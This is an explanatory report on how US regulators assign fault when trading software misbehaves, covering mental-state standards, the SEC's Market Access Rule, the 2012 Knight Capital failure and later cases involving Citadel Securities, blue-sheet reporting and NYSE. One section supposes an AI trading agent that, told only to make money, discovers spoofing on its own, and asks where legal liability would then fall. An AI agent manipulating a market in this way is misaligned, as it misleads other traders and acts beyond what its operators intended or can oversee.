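# Software errors and deliberate misconduct in financial enforcement, and what they imply for AI agents

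## How regulators assign fault when a computer trades

Financial enforcement means investigating and punishing breaches of market rules. For most of its history it dealt with people, such as brokers who lied to clients or traders who cornered the supply of a crop. Computer programs now decide much of the trading on stock and futures exchanges. When a program trades in a way it shouldn't, an agency has to work out whether the firm behind it broke the law, and which law. An engineer may have made a mistake that cost the firm more than anyone else, or a trader may have written the program to cheat. The rules treat these cases alike in some respects and differently in others. A firm can be penalized for a defect that nobody intended and that hurt nobody. But a program that misleads a whole market can fall outside the main US manipulation offences because no person meant it to happen.

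### The agencies and the market

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the markets in shares and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees derivatives, which are contracts, such as futures, whose value depends on the price of something else. Both agencies bring civil cases, and only criminal prosecutors can seek prison sentences. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body, supervises brokerage firms alongside the SEC.

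In a report summarised by the trade outlet A-Team Insight, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asks firms to consider how their algorithms might affect market integrity. In the European Union, national authorities supervise firms, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tries to keep their supervision consistent. In February, ESMA (2026) sent these authorities a briefing on algorithmic trading, which also touches on AI because firms now use it more.

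An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, often at a stated price or better. The sender can normally cancel it until another trader takes the other side. Waiting orders matter even if they never lead to a trade, because other people read them as signs of supply and demand.

Under US law, a broker trades securities for other people's accounts, and a dealer trades them for its own account as a regular business. According to the SEC's *Broker-Dealer Registration* guide, most brokers and dealers must register. Either is usually called a broker-dealer.

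Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* sets out the EU's definition of a trading algorithm, which is a program that determines whether to send an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes programs that only route orders to an exchange or confirm them. Some algorithms were choosing much more than price and timing long before the current generation of AI. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, gives the example of Dagger, a Citigroup system that traded across more than twenty markets and that an executive at the bank described in 2010 as self-learning. Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, also cites figures showing that a person needs 400 to 500 milliseconds to recognise and respond to something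 seen, while by 2012 the fastest firms could execute a trade in under 10 microseconds, some 40,000 times faster. No supervisor can catch a bad order at that speed, so any check to stop it has to run before the order is sent.

The firm best placed to run the check is usually the one with market access, meaning it can trade directly on an exchange or similar venue as a member or subscriber. A hedge fund without market access can send its orders through a broker-dealer, under the broker-dealer's identifier. According to FINRA's *Market Access* page, the broker-dealer is then "legally responsible for all trading activity" under that identifier, whoever originated it. The broker-dealer's responsibility for the orders does not determine what, if anything, was wrong with them.

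### Settlements and money

Much of the public record on trading-software failures consists of settled orders, in which a regulator publishes its findings and the firm accepts sanctions, usually without admitting or denying those findings. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), the firm signs an offer containing the terms, which go into an order if the Commission accepts. The agency gets a faster and more certain result but gives up the chance to prove its case. A settled order is therefore good evidence of what the regulator thought the law required, but weaker evidence of the facts, since no court has tested them.

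From 1972, the SEC would settle only with defendants who promised not to publicly deny its allegations. It dropped that condition in May 2026 and said it would not enforce existing promises. The CFTC dropped its own version in June, according to Orrick's *CFTC rescinds 'no-deny' policy for enforcement settlements* (2026). Firms can still settle without admitting anything, and they can now also publicly dispute the findings.

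These orders mainly impose two kinds of payment, civil penalties and disgorgement. A civil penalty is a punishment, and its size need not match anyone's gain or loss. Disgorgement requires the wrongdoer to hand over the profit from the violation. Morgan Lewis' *A Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers* (2026) describes the limits the US Supreme Court has placed on each. Since June 2024, defendants have had a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities violations. Disgorgement cannot exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and must be for victims.

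On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) explain in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* that the remedy depends on whether the defendant profited by interfering with someone's legally protected interests, and that a person can be a victim in that sense without losing money. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC obtained orders for $10.8 billion in disgorgement and interest, though one long-running case accounted for much of it.

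### One burst of orders, four states of mind

Suppose a firm's trading algorithm sends 30,000 sell orders to a futures market within a minute and cancels nearly all of them before anyone can trade against them. Other traders mistake the orders for real supply, and the price drops, then recovers a few minutes later. Whether the firm has broken a rule depends heavily on what the rule requires a regulator to prove about someone's state of mind. These requirements range from less to more demanding.

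Strict liability is at the bottom. It applies to an act or result regardless of the firm's state of mind or how much care it took. If the exchange capped the number of orders per minute and the rule made no allowance for accidents, the 30,000 orders would be enough to establish liability, and a record of flawless testing would be no defence. Real rules of this kind tend to be technical. For example, a person who must register with the CFTC and doesn't is liable even if the failure was an oversight. Only one of the US prohibitions on abusive futures trading that Scopino surveyed had no mental element. It bans buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, but it does not apply on platforms that match orders automatically, as nearly all now do.

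Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take. If an engineer released a new version of the algorithm without testing it in a simulated market, and nobody had limited how many orders it could send, a regulator would compare the firm's precautions with those of a sensible competitor. Negligence is a standard of conduct, though lawyers list it among the mental states, so a firm that never considered the risk can still be negligent. Scopino's example from futures law is a fraud provision covering trading advisers and the operators of commodity pools (funds that trade futures). The adviser must have acted intentionally, but need not have known that the act would defraud the client.

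If the program had also produced two smaller bursts the week before, and the head of the trading desk had seen the alerts and left it running, that would look like recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known or obvious serious risk. Under the CFTC's formula, which Scopino quotes, conduct is reckless when it falls so far short of ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not realise what was going on. US courts do not entirely agree on how much the person must have known. One federal appeals court has held that a danger obvious to any reasonable person is enough, while another has looked for the defendant's actual state of mind. The disagreement matters because recklessness is often the minimum fault required for fraud. US securities fraud requires scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, which most courts extend to extreme recklessness but not to carelessness.

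Intent is the highest level on the scale. At this level, a trader designed the burst, knowing what the orders would look like to everyone else and planning to cancel them. That plan to cancel is the core of spoofing, the offence closest to these facts. Some offences also require specific intent, which means the person wanted a particular result. To prove price manipulation in futures, for instance, the CFTC has to show that the accused acted with the purpose of causing a price that legitimate supply and demand would not have produced. A trader who wanted only to test how fast the exchange processed cancellations would have acted deliberately but without that purpose.

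The exchange's data could look the same in all of these versions. The evidence that distinguishes them is mostly in test logs, alert histories, messages between colleagues, and the code itself. Courts accept such circumstantial evidence because they cannot directly observe what someone was thinking.

### What a rule can attach liability to

Arguments about a case like this often confuse three separate questions: what the program did, what anyone intended, and what harm followed. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. A trader who floods the market with orders to mislead other traders, but fools nobody, has acted with bad intent without harming anyone. In 2012, a software failure at the broker Knight Capital did enormous damage, mostly to the firm itself, although nobody intended it.

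Harm can also be measured in more than one way. In the invented case, traders who sold during the dip lost money, while the firm made money if its algorithm was buying at the time. The price was distorted for a few minutes, which misled everyone who relied on it, including people who did not trade. The verdict on the same trading could therefore depend on whether a rule tests for investors' losses, the firm's profits or a distorted price.

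Intent-based liability depends on what the actor meant to do, and most US manipulation offences take this form. Harm-based liability depends on the damage caused. Regulators seldom base a case on damage alone; more often, it affects the size of the sanction after they have found another kind of violation. Effects-based liability depends on the conduct's actual or likely effect on the market, such as a misleading price signal, and does not require proof of intent or loss. European law uses effects-based offences much more than US law does. The US fraud provision for commodity trading advisors (CTAs) is loosely similar, since one appeals court read it as concerned with the effect on customers "rather than the CTA's culpability".

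A control-based duty requires a firm to have adequate safeguards, and the firm can breach it even if nobody is harmed. The leading American example is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers with direct access to trading venues to keep risk controls on the orders they send. The controls must be "reasonably designed", which is the language of negligence, but it applies to the system of safeguards rather than to any particular trade. FINRA acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Trading* page that even a reasonable supervision programme "may not prevent every possible failure", so a malfunction is not in itself a breach of the duty.

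The differences are clearest in two variations on the invented case. In the first, a rare bug got past the firm's good safeguards. In the second, the firm had poor safeguards, but the burst never happened.

| Basis of liability | What the regulator must show | Good safeguards, but a bug floods the market | Poor safeguards, but no flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | A person had the required guilty purpose | Not liable | Not liable |
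| Harm-based | The conduct caused damage | Liable if anyone lost money | Not liable |
| Effects-based | The orders misled the market or were likely to | Liable, unless the law allows a defence | Not liable |
| Control-based | The safeguards were inadequate | Not liable | Liable |

Control-based duties thus give the opposite answer to harm-based and effects-based rules in both variations. This difference is easy to miss because, when a program disrupts a market and its owner pays a penalty, people naturally say that the firm paid for the disruption. But the legal finding may concern only the missing safeguards, in which case the firm would have been in breach even on the day before, when nothing went wrong.

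Policy partly determines how hard an agency pursues each kind of case. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, Hodgkins argues that the current SEC has put fraud ahead of technical violations and that enforcement has fallen drastically as a result. For decades, Hodgkins says, the agency also enforced its preventive rules. Hodgkins is a lawyer at Covington, and other lawyers may read the history differently. Such a shift would most affect the enforcement of control-based duties, because breaches of them often involve no fraud.

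### When the program chooses for itself

In every version of the burst that involved recklessness or intent, a human had that state of mind. US law leaves little alternative, because only people and business entities count as legal persons, Scopino notes, and a company knows and intends things only through the people who act for it. Appeals courts differ on whether a plaintiff may establish a company's guilty state of mind by combining what several employees knew, but both views depend on what humans knew. If a program takes every step by itself, and the people who built and ran it neither intended the result nor recklessly disregarded the risk of it, the offences that require scienter do not apply.

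Scopino was writing about the automated systems of a decade ago. The difficulty is greater with an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, including trades. An agent told only to make money might find that flooding the market with orders and cancelling them is profitable, even if nobody at the firm had thought of it. Whether the agent "intended" to mislead anyone depends on how intent is defined, and lawyers and computer scientists offer competing definitions.

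An AI agent's operators might still be reckless in how they supervised it, as Scopino allows, and some of the offences would then apply. Whether they were reckless depends on what counts as an obvious risk. A firm could argue that it could not have foreseen the particular strategy its agent found. A prosecutor could reply that the obvious risk is putting a system in a market when nobody can predict its behaviour.

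If nobody can say what an AI agent intended, its firm could be held liable on other grounds. The firm could have to pay for any harm the agent's trading does, however careful the firm had been. It could instead be liable only for inadequate controls, and owe nothing for an accident that reasonable safeguards failed to stop. Liability could also depend on something else, such as whether the agent's orders gave other traders a false impression, or how its conduct would be judged if an employee had done the same.

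## The Market Access Rule and the Knight Capital failure

The SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule was against Knight Capital, a broker whose software malfunctioned on August 1, 2012. The SEC penalized the firm for safeguards that the agency considered inadequate since July 2011, more than a year before the malfunction.

### Why the SEC adopted the rule

Before the rule, many brokers let hedge funds and other fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's own market identifier. Some orders passed through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange, while others went there directly. The industry called direct access without prior screening "naked" access. Customers liked it because each check delays an order by a fraction of a second. The broker was responsible for these orders but might not know about them until afterwards.

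The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which sets out and explains the rule, cites an estimate that naked access made up 38 percent of average daily trading in US stocks. That figure was uncertain, as Lime Brokerage, which commented on the proposal, quoted estimates from 10 to 38 percent. In the press release announcing the rule (SEC, 2010), the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared naked access to handing your car keys to a friend without a license and letting him drive off alone.

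The SEC's main worry was speed. In its example, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also had real errors to point to. In September 2008, a burst of mistaken orders from one firm reportedly drove Google's shares down by as much as 93 percent. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker that traded through it went far over its credit limits. On May 6, 2010, while the SEC was still considering the proposal, US markets fell more than 5 percent within minutes and soon recovered. The SEC cited that crash to show how quickly a price shock could spread, but did not attribute it to naked access.

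Several commenters wanted the rule to cover only naked access, which they saw as the real danger. Others thought exchanges were better placed to run the checks, since every order ends up there. The SEC rejected both suggestions. It reasoned that a computer can malfunction whether the broker is trading for a customer or for itself, and that the broker should have primary responsibility for the controls because it answers for the orders. It also accepted that the rule might hurt small brokers, some of which used naked access to compete with bigger and faster firms, but decided that safer markets justified that risk. The rule's broader scope mattered in Knight's case because Knight's orders went to market through its own router, and a rule confined to naked access would not have covered them.

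### What the rule requires

Under the general duty in paragraph (b) of Rule 15c3-5, a broker with market access must "establish, document, and maintain" a system of controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The other paragraphs list what the system has to include.

The SEC deliberately left the words "reasonably designed" flexible because a broker that handles only small investors' orders may need quite different controls from one that serves high-speed traders. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes the choice of a dollar limit as a matter of reasonable business judgment. But the broker should be ready to show why it chose that figure, how the figure limits its exposure, and how it checks that the figure still makes sense. A broker can therefore comply with a limit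 that later proves too high, provided that it had good reasons at the time. Choosing a limit arbitrarily is a problem even if no order ever tests it.

Under paragraph (c)(1)(i), the broker must set credit limits for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must count orders when it enters them rather than when they trade, because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before anyone adds up the results. Some commenters objected that traders using certain strategies expect only a small fraction of their orders to trade, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC let brokers use a reasonable statistical model to discount the exposure, as long as they keep checking the model's accuracy. It also let a broker divide a limit between exchanges. A customer with a $1 million limit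 and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each, but the broker could not then raise the limit at one exchange because the customer had not used the limit at another.

Paragraph (c)(1)(ii) deals with mistakes by requiring the broker's systems to reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC's example of a manual error is a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000. A runaway program is harder to catch because each of its orders may look normal, so it matters that the rule covers orders that are excessive "over a short period of time" as well as individually. Commenters pointed out that customers sometimes send similar orders deliberately. The SEC answered that brokers should consider a customer's usual trading patterns when deciding what counts as a duplicate.

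Paragraph (c)(2) requires controls for complying with other rules. The broker must block orders that break any requirement that applies before an order goes out, such as a trading halt or the short-sale rules. It must limit use of its trading systems to people it has approved. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but they may look for fraud and manipulation after the trades. A computer can check an order's price and size in advance, but manipulation usually becomes clear, if at all, only from a pattern of trading.

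Paragraph (d) puts all these safeguards under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer that ran the checks on its own orders would, in the SEC's phrase, be "policing itself". The broker may buy software from a company independent of the customer, but it must investigate whether the software works, and only the broker may adjust the settings. The one exception is that a broker can hand over some of the compliance checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end investor better. Even then, it cannot hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the safeguards.

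Finally, paragraph (e) requires the broker to review the whole system at least once a year and its chief executive to certify annually that the controls comply with the rule. Some firms asked whether a chief risk officer or an outside company could sign instead. The SEC refused because it wanted the most senior person in the firm to be accountable.

All these provisions concern the quality of the firm's controls, not intent or loss, so an examiner could establish a breach by reading the firm's documents and testing its trading limits, even if nothing had gone wrong. The Market Access Rule covers securities but not ordinary futures contracts, so it would not have applied to the 30,000 sell orders imagined in the previous section, which went to a futures market.

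### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settled order that ended the case, gives the fullest description of what went wrong.

The failure began in a router called SMARS. Knight's other systems passed customers' orders to SMARS as "parent" orders, which SMARS split into smaller "child" orders and sent to exchanges. A parent order to buy 5,000 shares might go out as a series of child orders for a few hundred each, depending on how many shares were on offer.

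The router had an old function called Power Peg, which included a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, where another application used it, and did not test Power Peg again. Power Peg stayed off for the next seven years, but if anything had switched it on, it would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

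The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A "yes" would send an order to the exchange's program on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

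SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, some orders intended for trading before the market opened caused an internal system at Knight to start sending emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on the warning. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they came in.

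When the market opened, seven of the servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously for each parent order it received, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass that information to the router.

Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. Several kinds of trade ended up in that account, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency and left the problem mostly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because orders reaching those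 servers now activated Power Peg too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. The rate was roughly 1,500 trades a second, somewhat higher than in the hypothetical example the SEC had used to justify the rule. (In its press release, the SEC (2013) counted 4 million orders, but in the settled order it counted 4 million completed trades and gave the number of orders only as millions.) Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also gone short by about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

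### Matching the failures to the rule

Knight had controls that screened for mistaken orders, including in its customer interface and order management system, but they acted before orders reached the router, where the orders multiplied. Knight also limited order prices to within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market. This limit did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

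The firm's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened. It could not block an order, and it sent no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so a person looking at the screen had to know them already. When trading volume was heavy, its reports were late and inaccurate. The account where positions accumulated on August 1 had a limit of $2 million, but no automated control enforced it.

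The table below matches the failures to the provisions the SEC found Knight had violated. The last column shows which breaches existed before the runaway trading and which arose only because of it.

| What the SEC found | Provision | In breach before August 1, 2012? |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate check on orders as they left the router, such as a comparison with the orders coming in | Rule 15c3-5(c)(1)(ii), on erroneous and duplicate orders | Yes |
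| No firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders automatically | Rule 15c3-5(c)(1)(i), on credit and capital limits | Yes |
| No adequate procedures for installing code, retesting old code or responding to an emergency | Rule 15c3-5(b), the general duty | Yes |
| An incomplete and partly inaccurate written description of the controls | Rule 15c3-5(b), on records | Yes |
| Reviews that did not adequately consider whether the router might malfunction | Rule 15c3-5(e)(1), on regular review | Yes |
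| A chief executive's certificate with the wrong wording | Rule 15c3-5(e)(2), on certification | Yes |
| Short sales that Knight marked as ordinary sales | Rule 200(g) of Regulation SHO, the short-sale rules | No |
| Short sales made without first arranging to borrow the shares, or having good reason to think it could | Rule 203(b) of Regulation SHO | No |

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, that he hadn't noticed it, and that he believed he was certifying the right thing. The error was still a violation, even though it made no difference to what happened in August.

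The finding about reviews is more substantial. When the rule came in, Knight's compliance staff made an inventory of the firm's controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An earlier accident might have prompted the question. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether another system could flood the market for a different reason. Daniel Hawke, who ran the SEC's market abuse unit, said in the SEC announcement that brokers must ask of every part of their systems "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

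The short-sale violations are closer to strict liability than anything else in the case. Regulation SHO requires a broker to mark each sale correctly. Before selling short, the broker must also borrow the shares or have reasonable grounds to expect that it can. Knight did neither for its unwanted short sales because it had never planned to make them. These breaches resulted directly from the malfunction, and the SEC's account of them does not depend on what Knight intended.

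The SEC did find that Knight had broken all of these rules "willfully". In securities law, this means only that the person knows what they are doing, and they don't have to know that it breaks a rule. Even this definition is hard to apply to short sales that Knight never meant to make. Because Knight settled, no court had to decide whether it applies.

### The bug or the safeguards around it

The missed server prompted the SEC's case, but the agency found that Knight had violated the Market Access Rule by lacking safeguards. It dated the violations from July 14, 2011, a year before the technician missed the server. Brokers first had to comply with the rule on that date, although some of its requirements took effect only that November. If the router had compared outgoing orders with incoming ones and shut itself off when they stopped matching, the same mistake might have caused only a few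 seconds of bad trades.

A bug can be hard to distinguish from inadequate safeguards, though. After any accident, it is easy to name a check that would have prevented it, as the SEC did when it said that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the events of August 1. If regulators always reasoned this way, a firm could never show that its failed controls had been reasonable, and the rule would amount to strict liability for malfunctions.

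This objection has little force against the finding about Knight's capital limits. The rule's text calls for limits that reject orders, and Knight's firm-wide tools could not reject any. That would have been a breach even if all eight servers had received the new code. The finding about installing software is more open to dispute, because the rule does not mention software installation and the SEC had to derive the requirement from the general duty in paragraph (b). But other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, so it is hard to argue that it was unreasonable to expect the same of the group that ran the router.

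*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reads the order as specific to its facts but advises other brokers to check their controls against it. One of the controls the note lists halts a system when that system behaves aberrantly. The expectation that brokers have such a control comes from the order, since the rule does not mention one.

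### Who lost money, and what Knight paid

The SEC did not accuse Knight of fraud or manipulation, and it charged no individual, although the trading had moved prices. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price changes of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half the volume. The same figures could have served as evidence in a manipulation case if a trader had planned the trades, but the trades resulted from a missed server.

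Knight, and therefore its owners, bore most of the known loss. The loss also left the firm with significant problems in its net capital, the financial cushion that brokers must keep. The following July, Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO. Some other people in the market got worse prices than they would have without Knight's orders, and some got better ones. The SEC did not estimate either amount.

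Knight paid a civil penalty of $12 million, a little under 3 percent of what it had lost on the trades, so the penalty added little to the financial deterrent of the loss itself. The money went to the US Treasury, not to the investors who had received worse prices. The SEC did not order disgorgement, and Knight had made no profit to give up. The agency did not explain how it set the amount, except to say that it had considered Knight's cooperation and the repairs the firm had already made. It also censured Knight and ordered it not to violate the same rules again.

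The settlement term most closely related to the fault required Knight to hire an independent consultant at its own expense. The consultant would examine how Knight developed and installed software for all its critical systems, as well as its order routers, capital limits and emergency plans. Knight could propose an alternative to any recommendation it thought too burdensome, but if the two sides could not agree, it had to do what the consultant recommended. The consultant would then certify that the controls were reasonably designed, and return within six months to check how they were working. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval, or give the consultant other work for two years afterwards. The SEC thus required a review of the whole system that had let one technician's oversight reach the market, although a narrower order might have required Knight only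 to delete Power Peg and fix the eighth server.

### What firms still get wrong

Brokers have had to comply with the rule since 2011, but FINRA, which examines them, still finds similar weaknesses. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a chapter on the subject. The 2027 edition came out on December 7, 2026, and gives more attention to AI agents, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

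FINRA's 2026 chapter, *Market Access Rule*, describes problems that examiners found but does not count how many firms had each one, so it does not show how common they are. Many of the problems concern the limits themselves. Some firms had not set reasonable limits, while others had chosen limits that did not suit their business or could not produce documents to justify them. Under a standard of reasonable design, a missing justification is a serious gap because the examiner can assess only the number.

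A customer may ask for more credit during the day to complete a large trade, and the broker may agree to raise the limit. FINRA found that some firms lacked adequate procedures for approving such increases, recording the reasons, or returning the limit to its old level afterwards. Without these procedures, staff can raise a limit informally and forget to lower it, which leaves the limit offering little protection.

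Some firms exempted some orders from their price checks, including those meant for the closing auction. Knight's price cap had a similar gap for the opening auction. Other firms ran separate control systems without checking the combined total, so a customer could send an excessive number of messages across different connections and exchanges without any one system detecting a problem. FINRA recommends that brokers that split a large order into smaller child orders compare the prices of the later ones with the market price when the first was sent. This shows how far the broker's own orders are moving the market, even if each step is small.

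FINRA also found that some firms relied on tools from exchanges and other outside suppliers without understanding how they worked. In some cases the exchange alone had set the financial limits, although the rule puts them under the broker's exclusive control. A firm's own controls may include "hard" blocks, which stop an order, and "soft" blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA advises firms to give employees written steps for that decision, have them record their reasons, and have someone else review those reasons later.

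Some firms also failed to review completed trades for signs of manipulation. Others could not document their annual review and had no list of the systems, controls and limits it covered. Knight's staff had faced the same problem in 2011 and 2012, when they had to spend considerable time working out what the firm's controls were before they could assess them.

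## Other system failures, from harmless errors to concealed ones

Nobody at Knight knew about the missed server before the market opened on August 1, 2012. Other firms have run defective systems for years, either because nobody had found the defect or because the people who found it left it alone or hid it. Regulators have penalized all these firms, but the charge has depended less on how bad the original mistake was than on what people at the firm knew and did next.

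### Errors that nobody had found

Citadel Securities, one of the largest brokers in US shares, handled about 35 percent of small investors' trading in them in 2023. In September of that year, it agreed to pay $7 million over a coding error that had gone unnoticed for five years. The SEC (2023) estimated in its settled order that the error had mislabeled millions of trading orders.

Regulation SHO, which Knight also violated, has two main marks for sell orders, "long" and "short", and a third for certain exempt short sales. A broker may mark an order long only if the firm as a whole owns more of the stock than it owes. The marking system therefore needs an accurate running total of the firm's holding in every stock.

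Suppose a client wants to buy 10,000 shares over an afternoon. Citadel Securities might buy a few hundred on an exchange, sell them to the client at the same price, and repeat this until the order is complete. Each pair of trades leaves the firm's own holding unchanged. But some clients asked for a single report later instead of a message about every small trade. To delay the report, the firm's programmers delayed the record of each sale to the client, and the system that calculated the firm's holding relied on the same record. For minutes, and sometimes hours, that system counted the shares the firm had bought but not the ones it had sold to the client. It might show 5,000 shares when the firm owned none. If another part of the firm then sold 2,000 shares, the firm would mark the order long when it was short.

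The mistake changed a mark only when the firm's holding was close to zero, since a firm that owns a million shares is long with or without an extra 5,000. The wrong marks went in both directions, and the SEC found that the delay did not benefit the firm or its trading strategies. A spokesperson quoted in *Coding error triggers US$7 million fine for Citadel* said that the error had affected a "de minimis percentage" of orders and had not made clients' trades any worse. The SEC's order also describes the percentage as small, but it amounted to millions of orders.

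Citadel Securities had controls meant to catch such errors. Its procedures called for a yearly review of the marking system, including the code, and two automated tools compared the marks with a separately calculated position every day. None of these caught the problem. Employees found it in September 2020 during an internal compliance review. They fixed it three business days later by sending the record to the position system immediately and delaying only the client's report.

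The SEC charged the firm only with violating Rule 200(g), the marking rule, and not with having poor controls, so the yearly review and the daily tools were no defense. This comes close to strict liability. In its order, the SEC described the mismarking as inadvertent but also found that the firm broke the rule "willfully", in the weak sense it had applied to Knight.

Regulators use these marks to look for abusive short selling. In the press release, the SEC (2023) said that the errors had also reached the firm's electronic blue sheets, the files in which brokers give the SEC and other regulators details of past trades on request. The harm was to the regulators' information, and the order identifies no investor who lost money.

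Errors in blue sheets have led to many similar cases. On June 29, 2026, a large broker-dealer agreed to pay $1.9 million over files it had sent between March 2018 and December 2023. According to *Broker-Dealer Settles With SEC Over Faulty Trading-Data Reports*, coding or programming errors at the firm or its suppliers had corrupted at least 19,571 submissions covering 51.8 million transactions. More than 90% of those transactions had a missing or wrong code for the type of transaction. The files also left out about 2.5 million trades, which is probably worse for an investigator than a strange code because nothing in the files shows that a trade is missing.

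Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026) adds that the SEC traced the faults to seven types of error, three of which the firm had itself reported. The firm admitted the facts in the order, as brokers in blue-sheet cases usually do. Those facts are therefore better established than the facts in most settled orders, including the orders against Knight and Citadel Securities.

A firm can face a blue-sheet case even if no one knew about the errors. In *Three Broker-Dealers Settle SEC Charges of Inaccurate Blue Sheet Reporting*, Almquist discussed three earlier settlements of between $1.4 million and $3.5 million and warned firms that "undetected coding errors" can lead to a finding of willful violation.

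Reporting failures can also accompany harm to customers. Morgan Lewis describes a FINRA case from the same month in which a broker failed to report more than 211 million fractional-share trades. The firm also carried out more than 110,000 such trades while trading in the stock was halted. FINRA fined it $1.1 million and separately ordered it to pay back $55,122 for the trades made during the halts. Most of what the firm paid was therefore not directly connected to customers' losses.

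### Warnings that staff missed or misread

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did get warnings before its systems failed on January 24, 2023. The case that followed fell under Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), the SEC's rules for exchanges, some private trading platforms and other organizations whose technical problems could affect the wider market. These organizations must have written policies and procedures reasonably designed to keep their systems working and secure, monitor those systems for failures, and act promptly to fix the problems they find.

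According to the SEC's settled order of March 6, 2026, *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC*, NYSE staff switched on the exchange's backup trading system for planned maintenance on the evening of January 23. When they tried to shut it down, they mistakenly sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. At about 11:00 p.m., an automated check on the backup failed because the maintenance was unfinished and the backup was still running. Staff noticed only the first reason and manually changed the result to a pass without asking a supervisor.

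The main system started just after midnight and ran alongside the backup for a while. The backup was the first to connect to the shared feed that publishes US stock quotes, and it sent leftover quotes, with a price and quantity of zero, for 2,824 of the 3,421 stocks listed on NYSE. The exchange's software treated any quote from that day as a sign that the stock's opening auction had already happened.

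Other alerts showed the staff that both systems were on. At 1:48 a.m. they shut down the backup and restarted the main system, which cleared its memory. But a separate system that handled market data still had the false record and sent it back to the main system. By about 3:33 a.m. the staff believed they had fixed everything.

An opening auction gathers the orders that have built up overnight and finds one price at which to trade them. At 9:30 a.m. the exchange skipped this step for the 2,824 stocks and matched whatever orders remained, some at prices far from those elsewhere in the market. Automatic safeguards paused trading in 84 stocks. NYSE announced at 9:48 that all its systems were working and did not discover until 10:09 that some auctions had not taken place. At 10:53 it still did not know how many stocks were affected.

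Exchanges later canceled more than 4,000 trades, and NYSE paid over $5.77 million to member firms that claimed losses, plus a $9 million civil penalty. The order finds two violations. NYSE had no written procedure for monitoring whether its auctions had happened, which breached its duty to maintain controls even before anyone touched the backup. NYSE also broke its own rule requiring an opening auction for every stock it lists. That breach occurred only because the systems failed, and the order does not connect it to anyone's state of mind.

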